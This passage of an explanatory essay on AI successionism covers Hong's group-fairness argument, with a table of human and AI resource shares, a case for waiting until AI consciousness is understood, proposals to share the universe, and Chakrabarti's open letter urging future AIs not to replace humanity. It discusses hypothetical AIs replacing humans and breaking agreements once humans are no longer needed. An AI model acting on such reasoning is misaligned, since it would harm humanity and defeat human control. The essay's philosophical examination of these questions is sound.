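
| Humans' share of resources | Value from AIs | Value from humans | Value of the world |
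|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 316.23 | 0 | 316.23 |
| 0.1% | 316.07 | 0.32 | 316.39 |
| 50% | 223.61 | 7.07 | 230.68 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The world is slightly better with a few humans than with none, so Beneficent Replacement is false. But the best share for humans is only about 0.1%. If humans started with everything, replacing 999 out of every 1,000 would still make the world better. Whether the remaining humans would have enough depends on how much there is to divide. About 0.1% of the Earth's land is an area the size of Bangladesh, while 0.1% of our galaxy would contain at least a hundred million stars.

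If *g* is the natural logarithm instead, an equal split is best, however efficient the AIs are. Hong presents his theory as a family of views and doesn't claim to know which function is right.

To show that we already care about groups, Hong imagines choosing between a shopping mall and a reserve for a dwindling population of polar bears. The reserve would give 100 bears 5 units of well-being each per year, for a total of 500. The mall would give 1,000 people 1 unit each, for a total of 1,000, but the bears would die out. Many people would choose the reserve, and Hong thinks fairness between groups could explain why.

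A successionist can ask why groups should matter when only their members feel anything. Hong's conclusion also depends on how we divide beings into groups. If every individual is a separate group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and AIs form one group, humans lose their priority. Hong suggests that groups matter when they help explain very large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and AIs would here.

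Hong also needs to avoid implying that we could improve the world merely by creating new groups, so he adds that we can't rank worlds that contain different groups as better or worse. This means we have no reason to create the AIs. But it also means that creating a new group by oppressing some people would not make the world worse, a consequence he finds unsavoury.

He assumes that sacrificing all of humanity would be wrong and looks for a theory consistent with that. His argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the assumption, but it shows that people can value only well-being without having to favour humanity's complete replacement.

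### Not knowing what would replace us

Hong assumes the AIs have well-being because he wants to test humanity's case under the hardest conditions, but he says it is an open question whether they could. A language model that learned from human writing can describe joy and pain whether or not it feels either, so its descriptions are weak evidence that it feels anything. Even conscious successors might have lives that contain little of value. They might feel only a faint satisfaction at each new paperclip, or start with good values and lose them after humans are gone.

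This uncertainty can be a reason to wait, even for someone who wants to maximize total well-being. In the island calculation that favoured replacement, humans produced 10,000 units of well-being a year, and AIs would produce 120,000 if they were conscious or none if they weren't. If there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, replacing the humans now gives an expected 60,000 units a year.

Suppose a century of research would settle whether the AIs are conscious. Waiting loses an expected 50,000 units a year, or 5 million over the century. Afterwards, the AIs take over if they are conscious, and the humans stay if they are not. The expected yield is then 65,000 a year, 5,000 more than if the AIs had taken over at once. This gain makes up for the loss after a thousand years, and over a million years it adds up to about a thousand times the loss.

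A successionist could answer that the research might fail. Nobody has a test for consciousness that works for every kind of mind, and if we know no more in a hundred years than we do now, we will have waited for nothing. We can't prove that other people are conscious either, but they have brains and a history like ours, and we don't have that evidence for machines. We can also reconsider a decision to wait, whereas the last humans couldn't undo their replacement.

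### Sharing the future

Many of these objections are compatible with humans and AIs sharing the future. Under one proposal from an online discussion, people who want an ordinary human life would keep everything within a billion light years of Earth, and those with grander and more impartial aims could have the rest. If the reachable universe extends about 10 billion light years, the nearer region would be a thousandth of its volume, the same share as in Hong's main example. One critic replied that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia.

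On Hong's figures, giving people a thousandth would reduce total well-being by only about 0.1%, which seems a small loss to accept to avoid what might be a terrible wrong.

In an open letter to future AIs, based on an earlier one by Häggström and others, Chakrabarti (2025) asks them not to replace humanity or damage the ecological conditions that people need to survive. An AI that thinks its values match ours should at least discuss replacement at length with a representative group of people before deciding on it.

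The letter mostly assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates us, so many of its arguments appeal to self-interest. An AI that destroyed life on Earth might later want it back, and restoring it would probably take a lot of resources. The AI might be in a simulation that people are using to test whether it is trustworthy. It might also create its own AIs one day, and would be safer if there were a norm against destroying one's creators. These arguments would be less persuasive to an AI that was sure of its power. Chakrabarti admits that the letter is probably quixotic.

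People would have obligations too. The letter promises that its writers will treat kindly any AI they believe deserves moral concern, but they can't promise that everyone else will. If AIs have interests, a fair arrangement would probably require people to stop treating them as property, give them legal protection and let them have some resources. People might also have to accept that AIs would make some of the most important decisions.

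Humans and AIs couldn't divide things according to their numbers, because AIs can copy themselves. Ten thousand AIs that doubled every day would outnumber eight billion people in 20 days. AIs would therefore have to limit their copying, or each side would need a fixed share that didn't grow with its population.

Such an agreement would protect people only if the AIs kept it once they no longer needed us, so we would need good reason to trust their values before giving them the power to break it.
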